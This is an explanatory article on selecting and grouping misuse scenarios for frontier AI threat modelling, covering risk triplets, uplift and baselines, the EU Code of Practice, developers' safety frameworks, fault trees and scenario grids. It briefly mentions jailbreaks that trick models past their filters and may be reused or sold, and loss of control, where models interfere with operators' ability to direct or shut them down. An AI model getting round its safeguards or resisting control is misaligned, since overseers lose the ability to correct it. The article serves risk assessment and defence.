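# Selecting and grouping representative misuse scenarios for frontier AI threat modelling

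## What misuse scenarios are and why a threat model uses only a few

A misuse scenario is a sequence of events in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, from the actor's first step to the harm itself. Developers and researchers write these scenarios to judge how dangerous a system could be if misused and what safeguards it needs. A threat model describes who could cause harm with an AI system, how, and with what result. Because the possible actors, targets and methods combine into far more scenarios than any team could study, a threat model uses a small set to represent the rest. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem decades before AI developers did, and some of the most useful vocabulary comes from them.

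### The basic terms, with an example

Frontier AI means general-purpose models or systems that can do many kinds of task and whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from a UK government text and points out that the frontier shifts as models improve. Its examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Misuse of frontier AI is hard to map because the models are so general. The developer of a chess program can probably list the ways to abuse it quickly, but a model that writes code, drafts letters and answers technical questions is useful to nearly anyone, including people with bad intentions. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations do not systematically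 list misuse scenarios.

In a simple scenario from the same paper, a moderately resourced criminal group attacks small firms with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses an AI model to harvest email addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages (fake emails that trick an employee into letting the attacker in). Each step now takes less skill and time. The group can attack more often, a larger share of its attacks succeed, and small firms lose more money.

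Criminals extorted small firms before they had language models, so AI does not account for all of the loss from extortion. The baseline is the level of risk when actors have no useful help from AI. Uplift is how much AI increases an actor's success, volume or reach above that baseline. Developers do not agree on what to compare with, so neither term has a settled meaning. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If a developer compares each new model only with the last one, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps rising. A baseline without AI avoids this problem, but it becomes harder to observe as more criminals adopt AI.

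A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to added safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself. For instance, it might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using the system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but capability thresholds much easier to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds. Scenarios link the two, because to know which ability should trigger safeguards, a developer needs some account of how that ability would lead to harm, and how much.

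### Two meanings of "threat model"

Readers who come from computer security will know "threat model" in an older sense, where the threats are to a system that needs protecting, such as the small firm's network. The analyst takes the attacker's point of view and works out which assets are worth stealing, where trusted and untrusted parts of the system meet, and how someone might get in.

In frontier AI work, "threat modelling" often has the reverse of its older security sense, where the system is what needs protecting. Here the AI system is the source of the threat, and the people harmed are in the wider world. Ziosi and colleagues warn that these are very different activities under one name. A developer needs both, since someone could steal the model itself, which is a threat in the older sense. But only the newer sense concerns misuse scenarios, and its scope is harder to limit. A security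 analyst can mostly stop at the edge of her network, while an AI developer has to consider thousands of firms it has never heard of and any other target someone might choose. Nothing in the model's design determines where that list should end.

### Risk as a set of triplets

The standard account of how scenarios relate to risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They argued that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole collection of such answers:

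R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

On this definition, the list of scenarios is part of the risk, so an analyst who leaves a scenario out has described a different risk. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) later added the word "complete" to the definition, to stress that analysts want all the possible scenarios "or at least all the important ones". It also described a scenario as a departure from the way things should go, which starts with an initiating event and runs until it reaches an end state. In the ransomware case, the initiating event could be the first phishing email and the end state the firm's loss.

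Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" and preferred "probability *and* consequence". Multiplying makes a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance, and they thought the two were plainly different. They proposed a curve instead. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, adds up the probabilities of all the scenarios at least that bad. The curve then shows the chance of losing a million dollars or more, a billion or more, and so on.

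### A working equation

For misuse, though, a product is a convenient place to start, provided that the analyst remembers what it leaves out. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the risk of a scenario from three terms:

risk = frequency of attempts × probability that the sequence succeeds × harm

They split the frequency further into the number of actors and the number of attempts each actor makes in a year, because AI could affect these separately. It may lead new people to commit crimes, and it may help existing criminals work faster. They also break down the probability of success by the steps an attack requires.

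This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms combine. Suppose 20 groups each attack 50 small firms a year, for a total of 1,000 attempts. To succeed, a group has to fool an employee (a 20% chance), take control of the network (50%), and lock the files before anyone notices (40%), and the firm then has to pay (50%). Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps worked. Their product is 2%, so 20 attacks succeed each year. At $100,000 each, the baseline is $2 million a year.

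If the groups gain access to a capable model, five more groups join because the work takes less skill, and each group makes 80 attempts a year, for 2,000 in total. Better phishing messages raise the chance of fooling an employee from 20% to 30%. The other steps are unchanged, so the full sequence now succeeds 3% of the time, resulting in 60 successful attacks and $6 million in harm a year. The harm has tripled, although no single factor has doubled. An analyst who looked only at the quality of the phishing messages would have estimated a 50% increase.

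The $6 million is an average, which TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* calls an expected value, and Kaplan and Garrick's objection fully applies to it. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $6 billion attack on a payment network has the same average, but hardly anyone would plan for the two in the same way. Murray and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating a range for each factor instead of a single number. They repeatedly draw values from those ranges in a computer simulation and report results in the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage", which is a point on Kaplan and Garrick's curve. The simulation still calculates the product, but the reported result keeps probability and harm separate.

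### Why a few scenarios must stand for many

Quantifying every scenario properly would require too many expert judgements. For each parameter in a scenario, Murray and colleagues aim to ask experts about roughly five levels of AI ability. At each level, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A scenario with twelve parameters would therefore need sixty such judgements from every expert, followed by a group discussion and a second round. One set of categories for actor, target and method yields 560 combinations, which would require more than 33,000 judgements per expert at sixty per combination.

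More money would help only up to a point, because even those combinations are categories that each contain countless scenarios. A critic of the *Reactor Safety Study*, a well-known analysis of nuclear accidents, argued that nobody should trust its result because the true list of scenarios is infinite and every analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick conceded that the list is always incomplete, but replied that this doesn't count against reactors in particular, since an analysis of whatever people would do instead of building reactors is also incomplete. They also proposed an explicit "other" entry for unlisted scenarios. I think the same reply works for AI misuse, as it does for any field where the list cannot end, but it leaves open how good a finite list has to be.

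Researchers who study the burial of nuclear waste have examined that question most closely. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, distinguish completeness, which would mean analysing everything, from comprehensiveness, which means analysing enough to determine whether the repository is safe. They found no accepted test for comprehensiveness. Analysts usually say that a comprehensive set contains all the "relevant" scenarios, but they don't agree whether relevance depends on probability, consequences or something else. Finland's nuclear regulator remarked that the scenario work for the proposed repository at Olkiluoto might not be comprehensive enough. Misuse analysts will probably find comprehensiveness harder to achieve, because criminals, unlike natural processes such as groundwater flow, sometimes look for scenarios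 that experts missed.

### What "representative" has to mean

To be representative in the sense the triplets require, a scenario must stand for a category of similar scenarios. Being familiar, vivid or the first one raised in the workshop is not enough. Kaplan and Garrick noted that the entries in their own table were really categories. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. They added that the categories should be mutually exclusive, so that the same event does not appear twice. Because the categories must also be complete, a good scenario set is a partition of the scenario space. The analyst divides the space into parts that do not overlap and together cover all of it, then studies one scenario from each part. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* calls a scenario that represents a set of likely ones in this way a "reference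 accident scenario".

A list of scenarios can easily count some attacks twice and miss others. If it has one entry for "ransomware against small firms" and another for "attacks on healthcare", it counts a ransomware attack on a village clinic twice. If those are the only two entries, the list leaves out a gang that uses AI to forge invoices, and the total is too low.

With a partition in hand, the analyst can add up the parts:

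total risk ≈ F₁P₁H₁ + F₂P₂H₂ + … + FₙPₙHₙ

Here F is the frequency of attempts in each part, and P and H are the probability of success and the harm for the scenario chosen from it. F has to count attempts across the whole part. The frequency of one gang attacking one particular dental practice on a particular day is practically zero, and using that figure would make the risk from ransomware look negligible. P and H come from a single scenario, so they are accurate for the part only to the extent that the scenario resembles the others in it. If one small firm in a hundred supplies software to ten thousand others, a scenario about a typical dental practice will understate the average loss unless the analyst puts the software suppliers in a separate part.

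There is usually more than one sensible way to divide misuse into scenarios. One team might divide cyber misuse by type of actor and another by type of target, and their lists would differ. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, recognised that this was a problem for the 1981 definition, which made the list part of the risk, because two methods would seem to give two risks for one problem. They revised the definition so that any analyst's list approximates a "true" set of scenarios, which belongs to the problem and does not depend on the method. They did not think the variety of lists mattered much in practice. Misuse analysts can still use different lists as a check, because two teams that have both covered the same space without overlap should reach similar estimates of total risk, and a large difference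 suggests that one of them has missed something or counted it twice.

Real scenario sets only approximate this ideal. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier AI risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios, none of them dominant. For example, passwords stolen in one attack can enable another, so adding up the risks of the separate scenarios gives a less accurate total.

To build a set of scenarios, the analyst first decides what they are for and which harms count. The analyst then lists the possible scenarios, chooses between typical, severe and worst-case versions, and groups those that lead to similar harm. After that, the analyst estimates the harm, allows for capabilities that nobody has seen yet, checks the finished set, and decides when to revise it.

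## Deciding what the scenarios are for and which harms count

A scenario set that suits one decision can be useless for another. A ransomware gang that attacks small firms is an excellent scenario for assessing whether a model's filters stop criminals, because gangs will try many ways around the filters. The same gang hardly matters when a developer is assessing whether the model could contribute to a national emergency, because it steals too little. A team therefore has to settle which decision the set will serve and which harms will count before it lists any scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues put both choices in the planning stage of risk management, which determines what kinds of impact get attention later and how much risk is acceptable.

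### Four uses of a scenario set

To set a capability threshold, a team needs the scenarios whose risk rises most with AI capabilities. Koessler and colleagues suggest deriving the capability threshold from a risk threshold by modelling how AI abilities could lead to harm and finding the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. They think a few key scenarios are enough at first. Suppose losses from phishing would exceed the limit once a model could hold a convincing email conversation, but losses from attacks on power grids would exceed it only once a model could find unknown software flaws by itself. A team that had modelled only the power grid scenario would set its first threshold too high. Koessler and colleagues also noticed that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how probable the harm was. Ignoring probability can make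 a threshold too strict, for example if the actors in the scenario could never get access to the model.

Evaluations, the tests developers run to find out what a model can do, need detailed scenarios more than varied ones. A tester has to know which tasks the actor would give the model, with what tools and how much skill. The EU's Code of Practice for advanced models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the misuse actors in the relevant scenario. Typing questions into a chat window may be a fair test if that actor is a novice, but for a professional gang, evaluators might have to give the model software tools, more computing time and extra training. If the scenario mentions only "cybercriminals", nobody can tell which kind of test is needed, or whether a model's failure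 at the task is reassuring.

The Code's rules on protecting models from theft precisely define an outside attacker without state backing. This attacker is roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, starting with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. A ransomware scenario could describe its gang in the same way.

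Testing safeguards also requires variety, but more in the routes to a harm than in the harms themselves. For example, trying ten ways to get the same phishing email out of a model is a better test than plainly asking for help with ten different crimes. Under the Code, developers must test their safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and similar pressure, and consider how likely a safeguard is to become less effective.

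A release decision is the most demanding use of a scenario set, because it depends on the total risk. The set has to cover every part of the scenario space that contributes much to that risk, including common, unremarkable crimes. The risk limit also has to match the scope of the set. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, where regulators once applied a separate limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ to each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). To simplify licensing, they replaced these with a single limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for all three combined, which is about the same total. A developer who has analysed only three scenarios out of ten cannot fairly compare their combined risk with a limit meant for all ten, and must either tighten the limit or estimate the risk from the other seven.

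A team can draw all four sets from one long list of scenarios, but the sets will probably differ.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply, although it states that doing so is not conclusive evidence. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

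Three short measures govern scenarios. Measure 2.1 tells companies to identify "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that are specific to the most capable models, and it combines an open search with a fixed list. In the search, a company compiles risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on incidents, near misses and what it knows about similar models, then decides which of these risks are systemic. Whatever the search turns up, the company must also consider four named risks:

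- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Loss of control does not require an ill-intentioned user, so it falls mostly outside misuse. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code says that a model can add to the risk by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the damage an attack could do. The first calls for a scenario about a novice who could not have attacked before, and the second for one about an expert who can now cause more damage.

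Measure 2.2 of the Code requires companies to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk, with an appropriate number and level of detail. The Code sets no minimum. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company has to work out from that purpose how many scenarios it needs. Measure 3.3 then requires the company to build on those scenarios to model each risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. The Code uses the term "risk modelling" to avoid the older sense of "threat modelling".

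A company's scenarios can also affect how much outside scrutiny a later model receives. The Code exempts a model from independent external evaluation for a given risk if it is at least similarly safe to an earlier model that qualifies as a reference. One condition is that the company foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. This is easier to meet with a few broad scenarios than with many precise ones, because a scenario like "criminals use the model to attack businesses" already covers almost any attack on a business that a new model might make possible. Other conditions, such as benchmark scores no higher than the earlier model's, keep the advantage of vague wording small but don't remove it.

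### Which harms developers count

Developers' safety frameworks cover far fewer harms than their models could cause. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveys the frameworks of the forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). According to the paper, such frameworks best suit risks where the model adds something that existing tools, such as search engines, do not, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could be instantaneous or irreversible. Each of the six frameworks covered at least two of three domains: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the AI.

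OpenAI applies a similar filter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a second list, "Research Categories", for areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet qualify. The company is still developing threat models for these areas, which included nuclear and radiological risks when it introduced the list in 2025.

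The "measurable" criterion shows how the purpose of a set of scenarios affects which harms it should include. The criterion makes sense in a framework that triggers safeguards when a test result passes a threshold, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. It would be a bad rule for estimating total risk, because harms that nobody can test for still add to the total.

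The same revision removed persuasion. OpenAI argued in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would handle persuasion by other means, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society has to provide part of the solution but did not accept that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. The first version of the framework had set its highest level of danger at content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief.

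Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, later added harmful manipulation to its framework, along with further protocols for models that might interfere with their operators' control. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU rules. It includes harmful manipulation, as the EU Code requires. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, however, and the two documents differ on whether manipulation counts as a serious risk.

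Meta's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum described it in 2025, starts from outcomes. Meta identifies a catastrophic outcome, works out which capabilities are essential to the scenario that leads to it, and rates the model "Moderate", "High" or "Critical" for its planned release. Analysts can also start from a model's abilities and imagine what people might do with them. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches. Working back from outcomes keeps attention on serious harm, but it can miss harms that nobody thought to start from. Working forward from abilities is more likely to catch those harms, but it also produces many scenarios that lead to nothing serious.

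These criteria keep changing. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra neared the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal) noted that much of the framework dates from 2023. By August 2026, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in it. A scenario set built on such criteria should record which version it used.

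All of these filters would exclude the ransomware gangs from the earlier example, who caused $6 million of harm a year. The Frontier Model Forum's threshold for large-scale economic damage is tens of billions of dollars. At $100,000 per attack, gangs would need 100,000 successes to reach even $10 billion. If they did that in a year, a framework that adds up annual losses would include them, but one that judges single events would still exclude them. Koessler and colleagues think that limits on developers are especially justified where a single event causes large-scale harm and no company further down the chain could be held responsible for it. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but the victims of 100,000 small attacks lose as much in total as the victims of one $10 billion event. A team should decide early whether "severe" applies to each event or to the yearly total, because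 the choice can determine whether a whole class of crime is included.

Developers also need to decide whether to limit the harms they count by time, place and cause. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 12-month limit would suit the business year but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Place probably needs no limit, since developers sell their services worldwide. For cause, they suggest the legal "but for" test, which counts a harm only if it would not have occurred without the model, perhaps restricted to direct effects. That restriction would include harm by malicious users but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

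### Choosing a unit of harm

Harm is usually measured in deaths and money, and far less often in disruption, which is hard to quantify. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. The definition used by FEMA, the American emergency agency, has no numerical thresholds and also includes disruption to infrastructure, national morale and the functions of government.

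A developer has good reason to measure cyber and biological risks in the same unit, because it can then set equally strict limits for both and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main attractions of risk thresholds. But somebody has to decide how many dollars a life is worth, and readers can't tell from the final number that anyone made that choice.

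Measuring all harm in a single unit can also change which of two scenarios ranks as worse. For example, one gang might lock the files of a regional bank, which loses $5 million. Another might lock the records of a rural hospital, which spends $200,000 on recovery and turns ambulances away for four days. The bank attack costs 25 times as much, but the hospital attack may be the only one that kills anyone. If the team ranks its scenarios by cost and keeps the top ten, it could drop the hospital attack before considering the harm to patients.

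Totals also hide how harm is distributed. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recall a comparison by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered nuclear risk analysis. The total is 365 days of disability whether one person is disabled for a year or 365 people are disabled for one day each. Under what Starr called an individual value system, society regards the first case as worse.

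Some regulators reduce the permitted probability of an accident faster than its death toll rises. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, where an accident that kills ten people may have a yearly probability of at most one in 100,000. Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts that limit a hundredfold, so the limit for a thousand deaths is one in a billion. A rule that limited only expected deaths would cut the limit only tenfold for each such rise.

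It is safest to record each scenario's harm in several units and convert them only if a decision requires it. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are fairly easy to measure, such as deaths, but warn against neglecting disinformation or social disruption just because nobody has good metrics for them yet. Harmful manipulation, for example, is one of the EU's four named risks, but a team that counts only deaths and dollars would probably score it near zero.

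### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a kind of misuse, and marginal risk is the part that a particular model adds. For crimes that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to set limits on marginal risk. They want developers to express the increase as an amount of harm rather than a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

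As with uplift, the difficulty is the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum found different answers among its members in June 2025:

| Developer | Point of comparison |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The situation in 2023, when assessing a model before safeguards |
| Meta | Whatever people could already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | Tools and information now available, including models that anyone can download |
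| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google | May adjust security levels if widely available models are about as capable and have caused no severe harm |

Anthropic is now on the third version of its policy, and OpenAI is revising its framework, so the table is more a record of the options than a guide to current rules. Only Anthropic's comparison had a fixed date, while the others change whenever somebody releases a better model.

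A moving baseline can hide a cumulative rise in risk, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a type of fraud costs $1 billion a year before AI, and developers may release any model that adds no more than 10% to the current level. If nine models come out in turn and each adds 8%, they all pass, but the fraud ends up costing about $2 billion a year (1.08⁹ ≈ 2.0). If the baseline had stayed at $1 billion, the second model would have failed the 10% limit, because it would have brought the total to 17% above the baseline.

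A fixed baseline also has problems. The Forum objects that it could handicap a careful developer while others carry on, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. There is also a practical argument for the moving comparison, because withholding a model protects almost nobody if criminals can already download one that is just as useful to them. But each company can truthfully say this about its own release, and the total still doubles. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse version, in which companies count their competitors' *expected* models in the baseline. Each company could then behave recklessly because it assumes that the rest will.

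The choice of baseline also affects which scenarios are kept. Many models can already write a persuasive phishing email, so each new one adds very little to that crime. If every developer keeps only the scenarios in which its own model makes a clear difference, none of their sets will include phishing, even though it still causes losses. This may be acceptable for setting a capability threshold, since the ability is already widespread. A set meant to estimate total risk should keep such scenarios and report two figures for each, the increase in risk relative to today and relative to a fixed date.

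### The dispute over risk thresholds

Older industries often set numerical limits on the risk they will accept. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues, who report these figures, found no AI company with comparable limits.

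Khlaaf and Myers West regard this as a retreat from standards that engineers established during the Cold War. They argue that AI companies use the language of safety engineering without accepting its obligations. A company might promise in its framework that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but nobody can check that promise without a number or a definition. They contrast this with Safety Integrity Levels, a formal scale for how often a protective system may fail when needed. At level 1 it may fail 1% to 10% of the time, and at level 3 only 0.01% to 0.1%. They also object that AI companies both measure the risk and choose how much of it everyone else should bear, whereas Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring it.

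The paper mainly concerns AI inside military and other critical systems, where the danger is that the system fails. Its failure rates are harder to apply to misuse. If 2,000 ransomware attempts a year ran into a filter that met level 2 (a failure rate of 0.1% to 1%), between 2 and 20 would get through. That calculation assumes that failures stay rare and scattered, as they do when pumps and valves wear out independently. But a criminal who finds a working jailbreak will use it again and may sell it, and the filter could then fail nearly every time.

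The main reply comes from Koessler and colleagues, who prefer risk thresholds in principle but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base a release decision on. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rest largely on models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors. A strict numerical limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use risk thresholds to inform decisions but rely mainly on capability thresholds.

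Older industries also have no single standard that AI could be said to fall short of. Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable probabilities for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. The weakness of the estimates is a reason not to let a numerical limit settle a release automatically, but it does not justify leaving the limit unstated or letting companies choose it. The two papers largely agree on this. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit, and they note that companies already make the choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

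The EU Code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, add a safety margin, and explain why the result is acceptable. But an estimate can be a word such as "moderate", and for the four named risks, companies define their own tiers based on what a model can do. A company could apparently comply without stating how many deaths it would accept.

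## Listing the possible scenarios

Once a team knows which harms count and which decision its scenarios will inform, it can start listing them. Engineers have two standard tools for finding scenarios. Fault trees work backward from a severe outcome, and event trees work forward, in this case from something a model can do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both tools to the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

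### Working backward from a harm

To build a fault tree, the analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top and asks what would have to happen for it to occur. She joins causes with AND if all of them are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. She then asks the same question about each cause, until she reaches events simple enough to estimate.

In the ransomware example, the top event could be "criminals lock the firm's files". The gang has to get in, take control of the network and lock the files before anyone notices, so an AND joins these three events. The earlier calculation assumed that the gang gets in by fooling an employee, with a 20% chance. A fault tree prompts the analyst to look for other ways in and join them with OR. Suppose the gang could also use a stolen password (10%) or a flaw in software that the firm forgot to update (8%). If the three routes are independent and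 the gang tries them all, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.92) ≈ 34%

If the next two steps still have 50% and 40% chances of success, the gang locks the files about 7% of the time, compared with 4% using phishing alone.

The tree also generates scenarios. Each minimal cut set, a combination of events just enough to cause the top event, is a candidate for the list. This tree has three, one for each way in.

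Backward search misses harms that nobody thought to start from, and it also misses causes the analyst doesn't already know. Ziosi and colleagues describe a simpler, related method, the fishbone diagram, which shows the outcome as a fish's head and its possible causes as the bones. Citing earlier work, they report that the diagram is useful when a risk is very uncertain but poorly suited to causes that feed back on one another. Criminals create this kind of feedback. For example, if firms get better at spotting fake emails, gangs may switch to phone calls, which a tree drawn last year will not include.

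### Working forward from a capability

If a model can hold a convincing phone conversation, people could use it to sell insurance, but also to pose as a grandchild in trouble or to ask a company's help desk for a new password. An event tree maps the possible outcomes of one such use. It starts from an initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail.

Here the initiating event is a help-desk clerk resetting a password for an impostor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second login check stops 60% of intruders, monitoring catches half of the rest, and 70% of the firms whose files are locked recover them from backups.

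| Ending | Probability |
|---|---|
| The login check stops the intruder | 60% |
| Monitoring catches the intruder | 40% × 50% = 20% |
| The firm loses access but restores its files | 40% × 50% × 70% = 14% |
| The firm loses its files | 40% × 50% × 30% = 6% |

The last two endings follow from the same attack but cause very different amounts of harm. The fault tree above would not have separated them, because its top event was only that criminals lock the files.

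Forward search misses uses of abilities that nobody knows the model has. It also tends to miss harms that depend more on a weak target than on a strong model.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) uses both forward and backward chains because each covers some of what the other misses. Forward chains can draw on any available data about the system. Backward chains start from harms, including real cases, which keeps the analysis tied to concrete outcomes and helps to check whether the forward analysis is complete. For example, the paper traces mass manipulation back to sophisticated reasoning combined with knowledge of human behaviour. If a team has worked forward from both of these and never reached manipulation, its forward search has a gap.

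To help assessors decide where chains should start and end, the framework divides the subject into four categories: what the system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do (such as use the internet), and where harm could occur. Assessors take one entry at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this "bottleneck analysis", although a bottleneck more often means a step that takes an attacker a lot of effort. Assessors can then consider entries in pairs, because detailed knowledge of cybersecurity is more dangerous in a system that also has privileged access to a network.

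The framework deliberately favours breadth over depth, accepting "a mediocre answer to the right question". Murray and colleagues consider it systematic but say that it can produce an overwhelming choice of scenarios. Its categories overlap on purpose so that fewer hazards are missed. This overlap is sensible when searching for scenarios, but a team that wants to add up risks has to merge the duplicates first.

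### Combining dimensions in a grid

Trees explore one outcome or one capability at a time. To see the whole scenario space, an analyst can use a grid, a method also known as morphological analysis. She chooses a few dimensions, lists the possible values of each, combines every value with every other, and strikes out the combinations that make no sense. This is a small invented grid for cyber misuse:

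| Actor | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Private individual | Payment fraud |
| Criminal gang | Law firm | Ransomware |
| State agency | Hospital | Sabotage of industrial machinery |
| | Power company | |

There are 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations. Private individuals and law firms don't own industrial machinery, so the analyst can rule out pairing either with it. Each pairing occurs once with each of the three actors, so this removes six combinations and leaves 30.

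I would keep the amateur who attacks a power company on her list. The pair is unlikely because amateurs lack the skill, but help from AI may be what makes the attack possible. Murray and colleagues remove unrealistic pairs, such as amateurs against well-guarded defence targets, but they look separately for attacks that AI could newly allow. At this stage, I would strike out only contradictions and leave the unlikely pairs for the selection that follows.

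The count grows quickly because each new dimension multiplies it. Suppose the analyst adds the target's level of defence (weak, average or strong) and the actor's motive (money, spying or disruption), and then five levels of help from AI:

| Dimensions | Combinations | Pairs of values to check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 33 |
| 5 | 324 | 102 |
| 6 | 1,620 | 182 |

The number of pairs of values grows much more slowly than the number of combinations, so it is practical to check each pair for contradictions and use a spreadsheet to delete every combination that contains a contradictory pair.

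It is even better to leave out any dimension whose value the others already determine. To test a dimension, the analyst checks whether any combination of the others allows more than one value for it. If none does, she can drop the dimension and record its value as a description. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) keeps only actor, target and method, on the grounds that the target determines the level of defence, while the actor and method together determine the intent. Dropping the same two dimensions would reduce the five-dimensional grid above from 324 combinations back to 36.

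The test can fail for a single value. A large teaching hospital may have its own security team while a rural one relies on an overworked technician, so the analyst cannot infer the level of defence from "hospital" alone. The analyst could keep defence as a fourth dimension, which would give 108 combinations, but splitting "hospital" into two kinds of target would give only 45.

A cell in the grid, such as "criminal gang, law firm, ransomware", names the parts of a scenario but gives no sequence of events, which the analyst still has to work out with a tree. Each cell also has only one method, so the grid has no place for a gang that steals a firm's data and then locks its files. Finally, the grid can combine only the values that someone put in it.

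### Prompts for filling the gaps

Several older techniques help people think of what they have left out. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, engineers take each part of a system and combine guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" with its properties. For a pipe, the results might be no flow, more flow and less flow, and the engineers look for the causes and consequences of each.

Analysts use HAZOP to find departures from the way a system is meant to work, but a general-purpose model is meant to do almost anything. For misuse, it is probably easier to apply the guidewords to a scenario already on the list. In the ransomware case, "more" victims could suggest an attack on a software supplier that reaches all its customers. "No" ransom suggests an attacker who wants to destroy the files rather than make money. "Less" skill suggests a teenager who follows a model's instructions.

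The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, combines broader guidewords, such as timing and amount, with "what if" questions. What if the gang attacks on the first night of a long holiday? What if it demands so little that most firms pay and never tell the police? The second leads to a scenario that could cause large total losses but hardly appear in crime statistics.

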